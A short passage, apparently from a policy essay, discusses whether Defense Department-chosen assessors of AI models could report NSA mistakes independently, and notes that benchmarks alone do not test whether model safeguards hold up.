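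The assessors would not be fully independent. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already funds much of their work, so they might hesitate to report an NSA mistake. They could send their findings to Congress as well as to the agencies, which would make an unwelcome result harder to suppress. But even a perfect benchmark would show only which models are dangerous without their safeguards, and someone would still have to red-team the safeguards.
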